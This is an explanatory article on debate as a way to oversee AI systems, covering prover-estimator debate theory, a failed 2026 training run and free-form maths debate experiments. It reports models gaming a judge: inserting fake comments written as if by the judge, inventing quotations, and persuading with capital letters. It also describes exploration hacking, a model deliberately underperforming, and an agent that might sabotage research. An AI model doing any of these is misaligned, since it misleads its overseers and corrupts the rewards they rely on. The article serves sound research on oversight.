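Bob could instead lower his estimate for each trial to 0.8, in the way that harms Alice most. He says there is a 70% chance that all three trials found a benefit, and a 10% chance for each of the three cases in which only one did. The claim is then true 70% of the time, so Alice earns only 2/3 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.2 in that round. But she earns another 0.2 in the last round, because the oracle confirms a trial that Bob put at 0.8. Her total is again 0.578.

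The table shows Alice's average rewards against five ways of playing Bob.

| Bob's estimate for the claim | His estimate for each trial | Opening reward | Consistency reward | Last-round reward | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1 (honest) | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.4 | 1 (honest) | 0.178 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.578 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.178 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.578 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.178 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.578 |
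| 1 (honest) | 0.8 | 0.444 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.444 |

An honest Bob concedes 0.444. If he opens at 0.4, he loses a further 0.133, whichever of the three continuations he chooses. He would do even worse if his doubts about the trials were independent. With each trial at a probability of 0.8, the claim would then come out true 89.6% of the time, and Alice would earn 0.708.

The totals match because of the weights. Lowering each trial by s reduces what Bob concedes in the consistency round by at most r × ρ × s. Since r is 1/ρ, this is at most s, the amount he concedes in the last round. If every weight were 1, Bob could concede less by lying. If he opened at 0.4 and put each trial at 0.6, he would concede 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8, while an honest Bob would concede 1.

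In longer debates the same cancellation happens at every level. If Bob's opening estimate is wrong by e, and Alice always picks the subclaim where he is furthest off, her average total is at least

rᵈ⁺¹ + (rᵈ − rᵈ⁺¹) × e

Bob therefore cannot do better than to open honestly, and an honest Alice always earns at least rᵈ⁺¹, or 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. This is the completeness half of the main theorem, and it applies to questions for which Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly.

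### Which move pays for the lie

In the second row of the table, Bob's only false estimate is his opening 0.4. The penalty for it comes a round later, just after he gives three correct probabilities. If a trainer credited each reward to the moves made in the same round, training would discourage those correct probabilities.

A common remedy is to multiply each move's gradient by the sum of the rewards that come after it. Once Bob has opened at 0.4, he loses another 0.4 on average in each of the three continuations, so none looks better than the others. The extra 0.133 then counts only against his opening estimate. It belongs there because that estimate is the only move in these rows that changes what Alice can earn under perfect play.

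The trainer can see this only by comparing debates. Bob's total is negative even when he is honest, so a loss of 0.578 looks bad only when compared with a loss of 0.444. The draws also add noise. In the third row, Alice gains 0.4 from the consistency check 70% of the time and loses 0.267 the rest of the time. A trainer could remove that noise by calculating the average directly from Bob's probabilities, but the noise from an uncertain answer in the last round would remain.

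The rewards locate inconsistencies in Bob's estimates, but they don't identify the false step. If he moves from 0.4 for the claim to 1 for each trial, the consistency reward shows that these estimates don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong. Bob can also shift his loss to a different round. In the fourth row his estimates are consistent, so only the oracle exposes the lie. In the fifth row an honest Alice first loses 0.2 and then regains it.

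Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training predictions, also compares successive estimates. It corrects each prediction towards the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. If a forecaster says on Thursday that Saturday has a 40% chance of rain, then raises it to 100% on Friday, the method uses the rise of 0.6 to correct Thursday's forecast. Bob's move from 0.4 to 1 is a rise of the same size. In both cases, something must also tie the last prediction to reality, because predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

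This is only an analogy. Temporal-difference learning itself assigns credit by changing the earlier prediction. In prover-estimator debate, Alice receives the difference as a reward, and the training method determines which of Bob's estimates changes. The debate also moves to a different, smaller claim each round, while the forecaster keeps making predictions about the same Saturday.

### When Alice hides a flaw

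Now suppose Alice claims that four statements are all true, when exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob first gives her claim a probability of 0, so she gets no opening reward. He then gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations in which exactly one statement is false. Her claim is false in all four, which is consistent with his opening estimate, so she earns nothing from the check.

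Each statement now has a probability of 3/4. If Alice picks one and says this is too low, she gains 1/4 three times out of four and loses 3/4 the fourth time, so her average gain is 0. Saying "too high" also gains her 0 on average. Bob would have lost three debates out of four if he had been forced to guess which statement was false, but here he loses nothing on average by not knowing. The rewards still don't help training find the false statement, but over many debates Alice can learn that the false claim earns her nothing.

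*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the first version, compares this kind of argument to a code submission that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where, and the programmer may not know either.

In that example Bob knew that exactly one statement was false. In general he may know much less, so the proof relies on a condition called indistinguishability: on average over the questions, Alice can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. Consider any test f that Alice could carry out with a limited amount of computation. It takes a question, a set of answers to the subclaims and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test,

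| average f with the correct answers − average f with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities | < δ

Alice's choice of a subclaim and a direction is one such test, and her reward is the number it returns. She therefore earns almost the same as if the correct answers were random draws from Bob's probabilities. In that case Bob's probabilities would be exactly right, so no choice would give her a positive reward on average.

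The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If a test can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, the proof shifts them slightly in the direction the test reveals, then repeats this with any other test that works. This method, called online gradient descent, needs at most about 9 × 2^q / δ² corrections, or 28,800 for three subclaims (q = 3) and δ = 0.05.

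The result is the soundness half of the theorem. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average total to

c / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance for imperfect indistinguishability. In the example with three trials, an Alice who is right about every question can earn 0.444. If she is right about 90% of them, this Bob holds her to 0.4 plus η.

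This half doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain from her dishonesty.

### How much computation Bob needs

Up to a constant factor, the size of the Bob in the proof is

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. At each step of his computation, Bob may run a copy of Alice's strategy. His work is therefore "comparable" to hers in the sense that he doesn't have to solve a problem, such as factoring, that is out of reach for both of them.

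The computation required rises steeply with the number of subclaims, q, because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims, about 10.7 billion for ten, and more than 90 digits long for 99. The theorem therefore treats q as a small fixed number.

Depth also adds to Bob's computation. For the incentive to matter, η has to be small compared with the honest reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so his computation grows roughly as ρ²ᵈ. Reading the whole tree of subclaims takes about qᵈ steps, so at large depths Bob's bound is lower only if ρ² is less than q. The three-trial split meets this condition, since 1.5² is 2.25, which is less than 3. But if the hidden constant and n are both 1, and η is 5% of the honest reward, Bob's bound falls below the size of the full tree only at about 80 levels, where both would take far too many steps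 for any computer. The bound comes from a general proof, and a trained model might find good probabilities with much less computation.

### Which arguments are stable

Suppose t of the subclaims are true and the claim needs at least m true subclaims. Overturning the claim takes errors about at least t − m + 1 of the true ones. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of errors among them is at most tε. The probability of t − m + 1 errors is therefore at most tε / (t − m + 1), which gives

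ρ = t / (t − m + 1)

For three true trials and a majority of two, this is 3/2.

A conjunction is true only if all q subclaims are true, so t and m both equal q, and ρ = q. Bob can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being the only false one. Each probability is then off by just 1/q, but together they imply that the claim is certainly false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate a stable argument with the question of whether most studies show that a drug works. If two thirds of them do, overturning the majority would require at least a quarter of the studies in favour to be wrong, as in the example with 99 papers. So ρ is 4 however many studies there are, except that rounding makes it slightly smaller when the number is limited.

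These values determine how strong the training signal is. If Bob has to guess where a single flaw is hidden, he finds it about once in qᵈ debates. Prover-estimator debate gives honesty an average advantage of about 1/ρᵈ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about ρᵈ debates are enough for a meaningful signal. The table compares the two for five-level arguments with the same form at every level.

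| Form of the argument | q | ρ | qᵈ | ρᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3, all true | 3 | 1.5 | 243 | 7.6 |
| Majority of 99, of which 66 true | 99 | 3.9 | 9.5 billion | 880 |
| Majority of 99, of which 50 true | 99 | 50 | 9.5 billion | 313 million |
| Conjunction of 4, all true | 4 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Step-by-step proofs gain nothing, because every step has to be right. The midpoint protocol divides a computation into two halves that must both be correct, so ρ is 2 at every level. For a computation of a million steps, prover-estimator debate would give an honest Alice a reward of only 1/2²¹, about one two-millionth. The rows with 99 studies show a much larger reduction in the number of debates, but splitting a claim into so many parts at once would require too much work from Bob.

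The estimate of ρᵈ debates may also be too low. If Bob puts the last claim at 50%, the reward for a single debate goes up or down by 0.5 depending on the oracle's answer. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Alice's honest reward is only 1/4,096. To detect an average difference that small amid this noise, a trainer would need on the order of (0.5 × 4,096)², or four million, debates instead of 1,024.

The random search in Li and colleagues' protocol also takes about ρᵈ debates, but without round rewards. Bob chooses each subclaim with a probability that depends on how much it matters to the argument. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss proves that she gave a false answer or broke the rules for her argument. So the saving comes from the argument's stability, and a terminal reward is enough to obtain it.

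Their protocol also has stronger guarantees. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, and this holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy Bob needs to limit a dishonest Alice depends on hers, and the guarantee is an average over many questions.

### Does an honest debater have a stable argument?

In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of stability, if Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, he should give the claim perhaps 95%. A claim decided by a majority of three subclaims meets this standard if Bob's errors are independent, since its probability is then 97%. If he correlates his errors in the most harmful way, the probability falls to 85%. The revised definition also covers this harmful case, and allows the error to grow by a factor of ρ.

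For the first version, they proved that stable arguments exist whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent pieces of evidence. The method goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by taking majority votes. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Two studies that used the same flawed data, for example, shouldn't count as independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could reliably recognise such cases.

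Barnes, who had led the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on the post but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original 2020 post, where the honest arguments were also long and fragile. An honest Alice in one of the physics debates might know the right answer but have no stable argument for it.

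The disagreement therefore depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments for what they know. Barnes thought the debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters have seen the textbook's proof and the judge hasn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't obvious what independent evidence for that would look like.

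Alice also has to know the answers to her subclaims. Irving explained that without this requirement, algebra could turn almost any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, but the debaters might have no way to answer the new subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where every step has to be right anyway, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

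### Training the two debaters

The theorem about training uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other player responds as well as possible. If Alice has a stable argument that she can defend for all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at any such equilibrium, even if both debaters play only close to their best.

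This condition becomes very strict in deep debates because the honest reward is so small that a few questions on which Alice loses heavily could outweigh it. With five levels, a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows about one question in 1,100 to lack a stable argument when ρ = 1.5, and only one in 410,000 when ρ = 4.

To approach this equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Her rewards then come from debates against a Bob who has had time to adapt to her. This should also improve credit assignment, because a lie that works only on a badly trained Bob would earn Alice less by the time she is next updated.

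They also recommend that Alice propose and defend a solution while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible her evidence is. Bob's probabilities could come from asking a model the same question many times, or from the probabilities it gives to the tokens "true" and "false". A trainer could monitor progress by tracking Alice's average reward, which should stay below a known level if she has no stable arguments she can defend.

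None of this ensures that training will find the right strategy for Bob. Nobody can run the procedure in the proof, because every correction to his probabilities requires knowing the correct answers. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist even if no learner can find it, and that research on debate has largely ignored this problem.

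In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and learn from one yes-or-no verdict per question. For some problems, opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. In some debate problems that take m mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts lead to at least a constant multiple of m × k mistakes. These results don't directly apply to prover-estimator debate, because numerical rewards in each round provide more information than a single verdict.

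Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar model that could see her reasoning or her context, but said that a stronger Alice might make arguments that Bob can't answer.

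Human judgements decide the last round, so bias in them causes a different problem. If people tend to reject claims that sound negative, Alice can steer the debate to a true claim with negative wording. Bob loses if he gives the correct probability and the human oracle rejects the claim, but if he predicts the biased answer, he may contradict his earlier estimates. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, and noted that it could make the answer wrong even if people checked every branch.

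Brown-Cohen and Irving suspect the exact protocol is too restrictive for a working training method. They would still have Alice split the claim and choose where to continue, require Bob only to express reasonable uncertainty, reward Alice in each round for predicting his inconsistencies, and have a judge check his estimate at the end.

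## An attempt to train prover-estimator debate with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one language model as Alice, the prover, and another as Bob, the estimator. Bob received a separate correction for each of his estimates, while Alice received a total for each debate. Neither clearly improved.

### Training on reading questions

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice split the claim into subclaims, Bob gave their probabilities, and they continued until they reached a claim simple enough to check. Guan and Hou replaced the oracle with stronger language models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, and took a majority vote over several checks of each final claim.

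Alice and Bob both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and trained separately for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, they held three debates on every question in a batch. Bob's weights changed after every iteration and Alice's after every fifth. This schedule followed the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. As a result, Alice received only about 20 updates.

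Bob's training minimized the Brier score, which is the squared difference between his probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). An estimate of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

Alice's training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three debates earned her −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, GRPO would discourage the first, leave the second alone and reinforce the third. She can learn even if her average reward is negative, as long as the differences between debates reflect how well she argued. A penalty also discouraged her from drifting too far from the starting model.

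### What changed during training

Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims the oracle called true, so he might have done as well by always giving the more common answer. His Brier score varied widely between iterations, though with fewer extreme spikes than in a comparison run where neither model learned. That comparison is imperfect because some of the untrained Bob's apparently perfect scores came from replies that gave no valid probability.

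Alice's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Her KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much her choice of words had changed, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen Alice would probably have behaved much the same way.

In training runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, Bob's scores still fluctuated and Alice's average reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run needed 200 GB of GPU memory and took four days to complete 120 iterations.

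Alice barely changed during training, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" and exploit Bob's weaknesses. The paper doesn't report how often the trained models answered new questions correctly, so the evidence of failure comes from the training curves and one sample debate.

### When the leaf has nothing to do with the claim

In the sample debate, from the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the leaf wasn't directly connected to the first subclaim. Bob's estimates were near 0.5 at every level, although he had the passage in his prompt. Guan and Hou say Alice often struggled to split claims coherently, but they didn't measure how often.

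Suppose the original claim is that a captain abandoned a space station because she feared a mutiny. Alice could support it with the subclaim that the captain had read the crew's messages. If she instead moves to the subclaim that the station had three decks, the oracle can easily check it against the passage, but the answer doesn't help explain why the captain left.

Suppose the original claim is as likely to be true as false. A relevant leaf might be true 95% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when the claim is false. If the oracle rejects this leaf, the claim is eight times as likely to be false as true, since 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The leaf about the decks is equally likely to be true in both cases, so the oracle's verdict leaves the odds at one to one. If a trainer used that verdict to reward or penalize Alice's original claim, the reward or penalty would be unrelated to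 whether the claim was true. This couldn't happen in the example with eight numbers, because the total is the sum of the two halves.

Irrelevant leaves would make Alice's rewards differ between debates for reasons unrelated to the quality of her argument. GRPO usually divides these differences by the spread within the group, so three debates that differ only by luck can produce as large an update as three that differ in quality. Updates driven by luck tend to cancel out over many debates, which would be consistent with Alice's flat KL divergence, although the drift penalty and the small number of updates could also explain it.

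Bob's labels may have had a similar problem. Guan and Hou write that the labels for the claims above the leaf on the path come from the oracle's verdict on the leaf, but they don't give the rule. If a true leaf makes the claims above it count as true, some labels will be wrong even when every split is coherent. In the sum of eight numbers, for example, 26 + 6 = 32 was true although the total of 32 was false. If the leaves were irrelevant, the labels for the claims above them would be close to random, and an estimate of 0.5 gets the best average Brier score on random labels.

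Bob's estimates may therefore have been near 0.5 because he couldn't judge the claims from the passage, as Guan and Hou suggest, or because he had learned that the labels were hard to predict. His training signal was more local than Alice's because each estimate had its own penalty, but he couldn't learn much from a penalty if the label it was based on was wrong.

### Differences from the theoretical protocol

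| Element | Theoretical protocol | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's training signal | The negative of Alice's reward | Brier score against the oracle's labels |
| Alice's reward | Pays for predicting the direction of Bob's inconsistencies, with a weight for each round | Encourages her to expose Bob's errors and reach correct answers; no formula given |
| Alice's call on each estimate | Too low, too high or about right | Not described |
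| Rule for combining subclaims | Agreed in advance | Not described |
| Bob's probabilities | One for every combination of answers | Either a joint distribution or independent probabilities |

The missing combination rule probably matters most, because a trainer can't calculate the consistency reward without one. Li and colleagues let the rule reject a split, but if it accepts one, correct answers to the subclaims must give the correct answer to the claim. Such a rule should reject a split that rests only on the number of decks, before that split affects either debater's reward. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their training didn't directly supervise the quality of the splits.

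Alice's training also lost much of the benefit of rewarding her in each round. It maximized her cumulative reward for the debate, and the usual form of GRPO applies that total to every token the model wrote. The total then works like a terminal reward, even if it is the sum of rewards from separate rounds.

Her negative average is also hard to interpret. In the revised protocol, she can always avoid one, because saying "about right" in every round earns exactly zero each time and her opening reward is never negative. Either she hadn't learned this strategy or the training didn't offer it.

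Independent probabilities would weaken the protection against obfuscated arguments. In the example with one false statement among four, Bob gave each statement a probability of 3/4. If the trainer treats these as independent, the chance that all four are true is

(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.316

Bob's opening estimate of zero was correct, but Alice could now profit by saying that it is too low.

### Is the failure structural?

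Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the theory. They argue that the failures are structural rather than a result of small models or a poor implementation, because gradient-based training doesn't reliably find the equilibrium the theory describes. But they also list small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and weak supervision of the splits as likely reasons for the lack of learning, and they describe the oracle's rewards as noisy.

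Bob's results don't fit the structural explanation well. His training didn't depend on a contest with Alice, because he only had to predict the oracle's labels. Alice could have made this harder by changing her behaviour as he learned, but it hardly changed. His task was therefore close to ordinary supervised learning, and he still didn't clearly improve. Poor labels or a weak model would explain that more directly than a conflict between incentives and training.

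The larger models also failed to learn, which gives Guan and Hou some support. But 8 billion parameters is still small, and 120 iterations on the same schedule would give Alice only 24 updates. The shallow debates should have made learning easier in one respect, because the reward signal would have been stronger than in a deep debate. With two splits and ρ = 1.5, the theory gives an honest Alice an average reward of 1/1.5³, or about 0.296.

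Guan and Hou describe two other baselines that could have helped explain the failure, but report results for neither. In one, a single model answers the question directly. If that model also failed to improve, the likely cause would be the task, the model or the amount of training. In the other, a challenger picks a subclaim to attack, as in earlier recursive debate, with the same limits on depth and number of subclaims. If that debate improved and prover-estimator debate didn't, there would be more reason to suspect that Bob's probabilities or the rewards based on them caused the failure.

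They also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore can't show whether prover-estimator debate solves the problem it was designed for.

Training with opposed incentives can work in a simpler game. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write and check solutions to grade-school maths problems. Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Their game had no tree of subclaims, so it avoided the problem of passing a leaf's verdict back up to the original claim.

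Guan and Hou propose a series of experiments to test the possible causes separately. They would first use leaf claims whose answers a program can check, then collect coherent splits from an untrained model and train Bob on them. They would train Alice and Bob together only after Bob's estimates had improved, and would introduce hidden flaws last.

### What a safety case requires of training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, and their argument about training has three parts:

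1. Models with realistic computing power can reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
3. This local equilibrium is also the approximate global one.

A proof would support the first part. For the second, Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and outputs that seem at least roughly reasonable. The incoherent splits in the 2026 experiment show that the models had not learned to play well. Someone who hadn't read the debates could mistake this for convergence, because the curves were nearly flat from the start.

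Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for the third part. Efficient methods can solve games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debate between language models is too large for them. Training might settle on a poor strategy, or it might take too long because defending knowledge that a model uses intuitively could require a very large tree of arguments.

A model might also engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding a successful strategy so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees, but one of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. The 2026 experiment came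 close to this by accident, since Bob kept training while Alice barely changed. But a steady reward for Alice is weak evidence if Bob can't learn, so the test needs a Bob who has already shown that he can improve.

A model can also fail to explore because it is weak. Suppose 5% of Alice's splits are coherent. Both splits in a two-level debate would then be coherent 0.25% of the time, and only about 0.75% of questions would have at least one such debate among three attempts. GRPO can't reinforce good debates that the model never produces, so Alice may need training on coherent splits before she can benefit from debate.

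Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, and worry more about systematic ones. Twenty updates may be too few for the random errors to average out. Their plan also requires training to continue after deployment, with the model's answers and actions subject to debate, so that the error rate stays low as the model's tasks change.

### Other attempts at recursive training

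As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a later or larger training run of a recursive debate protocol. In October, Li and colleagues pointed to a debate-like method for training mathematical reasoning at large scale, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the critique. In the 2026 training run by Kenton and colleagues, the judge decided whether Alice's whole original answer was correct, and the debate didn't narrow the dispute to a leaf. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* lists as future work protocols that encourage models to split problems into simpler subclaims.

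Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, so neither model has to keep adapting to the other's strategy. They haven't tested this with language models, and Alice would still have to learn to split a claim into relevant subclaims.

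## Free-form debates between language models, trained or scored on one verdict

Training has worked better with debates that have no tree of subclaims, though the models were far more capable than those Guan and Hou used. In the 2026 training run by Kenton and colleagues, debating made Alice's solutions more accurate. Each debate had only two or three turns, which makes it easier to investigate which turn mattered.

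### One solution and one critique

The tasks were maths problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

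Kenton and colleagues compared three formats. In the baseline, the judge reads only Alice's solution. In the two-turn format Bob adds a critique, and in the three-turn format Alice then adds a rebuttal. In all three, the judge decides whether Alice's original final answer is correct. If six of the judge's eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of between 50 and 150 words, and debaters were penalised for exceeding it. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text.

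Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% in two-turn debate. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct training. The baseline and debate differed more later in training. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. With Bob in the debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before.

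Bob's critiques therefore improved the solutions Alice learned to write, but that doesn't make a critique the decisive move in any particular debate. If the judge followed its instructions perfectly, Alice's final answer alone would determine the result. The critique and rebuttal that follow matter only because the judge makes mistakes. Bob gets the same reward for a good critique that prevents a mistake as for a bluff that causes one.

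### Why a short debate makes credit easier

Each player speaks once in the two-turn format, as in the write-out protocol, so the trainer has to divide credit only within a turn.

Bob's reward still depends on Alice, because a correct solution is harder to attack than a wrong one. To reduce this problem, the trainer picks one turn at random, generates everything before it once, then samples several versions of that turn and continues the debate from each version to the end.

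Suppose Alice's solution is wrong and Bob writes four critiques of it. One explains the flaw and wins all eight votes, while the other three are vague and win two votes each. His rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.4375. Subtracting this average from each reward gives an estimate of each critique's advantage, which is +0.5625 for the good critique and −0.1875 for each vague one. Alice's solution is the same in all four debates, so apart from randomness in the votes, the difference comes from the critiques. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm and don't say whether it subtracts the average, but their sampling makes the comparison possible.

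The estimate is noisier for earlier turns. In the three-turn format, each sampled solution is followed by only one critique and one rebuttal, so a correct solution can lose because of a poor rebuttal. Because the turn is chosen at random, only a third of the training examples update Alice's solutions, compared with half in the two-turn format.

Learning from the verdict can be slow even when only one turn is being trained, so confusion between turns can't be the cause. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained Bob's single turn using the known answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct classification. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that the judge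 was too hard to persuade.

### Adding Alice's rebuttal

Preliminary experiments with the standard judge found no advantage in giving Alice a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, and each additional turn helped.

| Format | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
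|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Accuracy peaks at 72.6%, then falls | Least reliable verdicts and lowest accuracy |
| Solution and critique | Accuracy peaks at 74.7% and holds | Better than the solution alone |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No advantage over two turns | Best, with accuracy close to that of two turns and the standard judge |

They report the weakened judge's results as curves and a ranking, without figures for the size of the differences.

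The rebuttals were not good arguments. Alice learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Bob invented quotations from her solution and falsely claimed she had misread the problem. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had in the two-turn format, and Alice's solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative positive sign for extra turns, but say Bob's critiques and Alice's rebuttals were not what they had hoped for.

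More precise credit assignment wouldn't remove these tactics, because the fault lies in what persuades the judge. If capital letters win votes, comparing several rebuttals to the same critique would reinforce the use of capitals more efficiently.

One sample debate shows how hard it is to tell whether a rebuttal mattered. Alice had correctly solved a pair of equations. Bob urged the judge to look closely at one of her derivatives, but didn't claim to have found an error. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the weakened judge ruled for her. Kenton and colleagues credit the rebuttal with enabling this verdict, but they don't report how the judge would have ruled without it. The judge's explanation confirms Alice's result and dismisses Bob's critique without mentioning the rebuttal.

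### Other attempts at training

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy rose in that study too, but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In earlier training studies, including Arnesen and colleagues (2024), debaters were assigned a side on reading questions with two possible answers, so each had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

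Studies disagree about how much Bob needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiment approximated training by generating several candidate arguments and selecting among them. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimizing them added little. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a critic that never learned did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. A fixed Bob can't adapt when Alice finds a new way to mislead the judge, but selecting better arguments from an unchanged model may not expose this weakness.

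### How much of the gain comes from the first critique

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers correctly. They measured the effect of different turns without training any models.

Alice answered either 976 competitive programming problems or 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which required inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and predicting the next grid exactly. Bob read each answer and decided whether to agree. Both debaters could be right, so the game was not zero-sum. They then gave two more rounds of speeches before the judge labelled Alice's answer correct or incorrect.

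Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with a format in which Alice defended her answer alone. They also tested both formats without the later speeches, so the judge saw Alice's answer and Bob's opening assessment in the first, and only Alice's answer in the second. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

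| Debaters and judge | Task | Full debate compared with Alice's defence alone | Bob's opening compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

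The gains are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. In the first row, the judge scored 0.661 with Alice's answer alone, 0.846 after Bob's opening and 0.833 after the later speeches, so the whole gain came from the opening. In the successful pairings, the judge improved mostly at recognizing wrong answers. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

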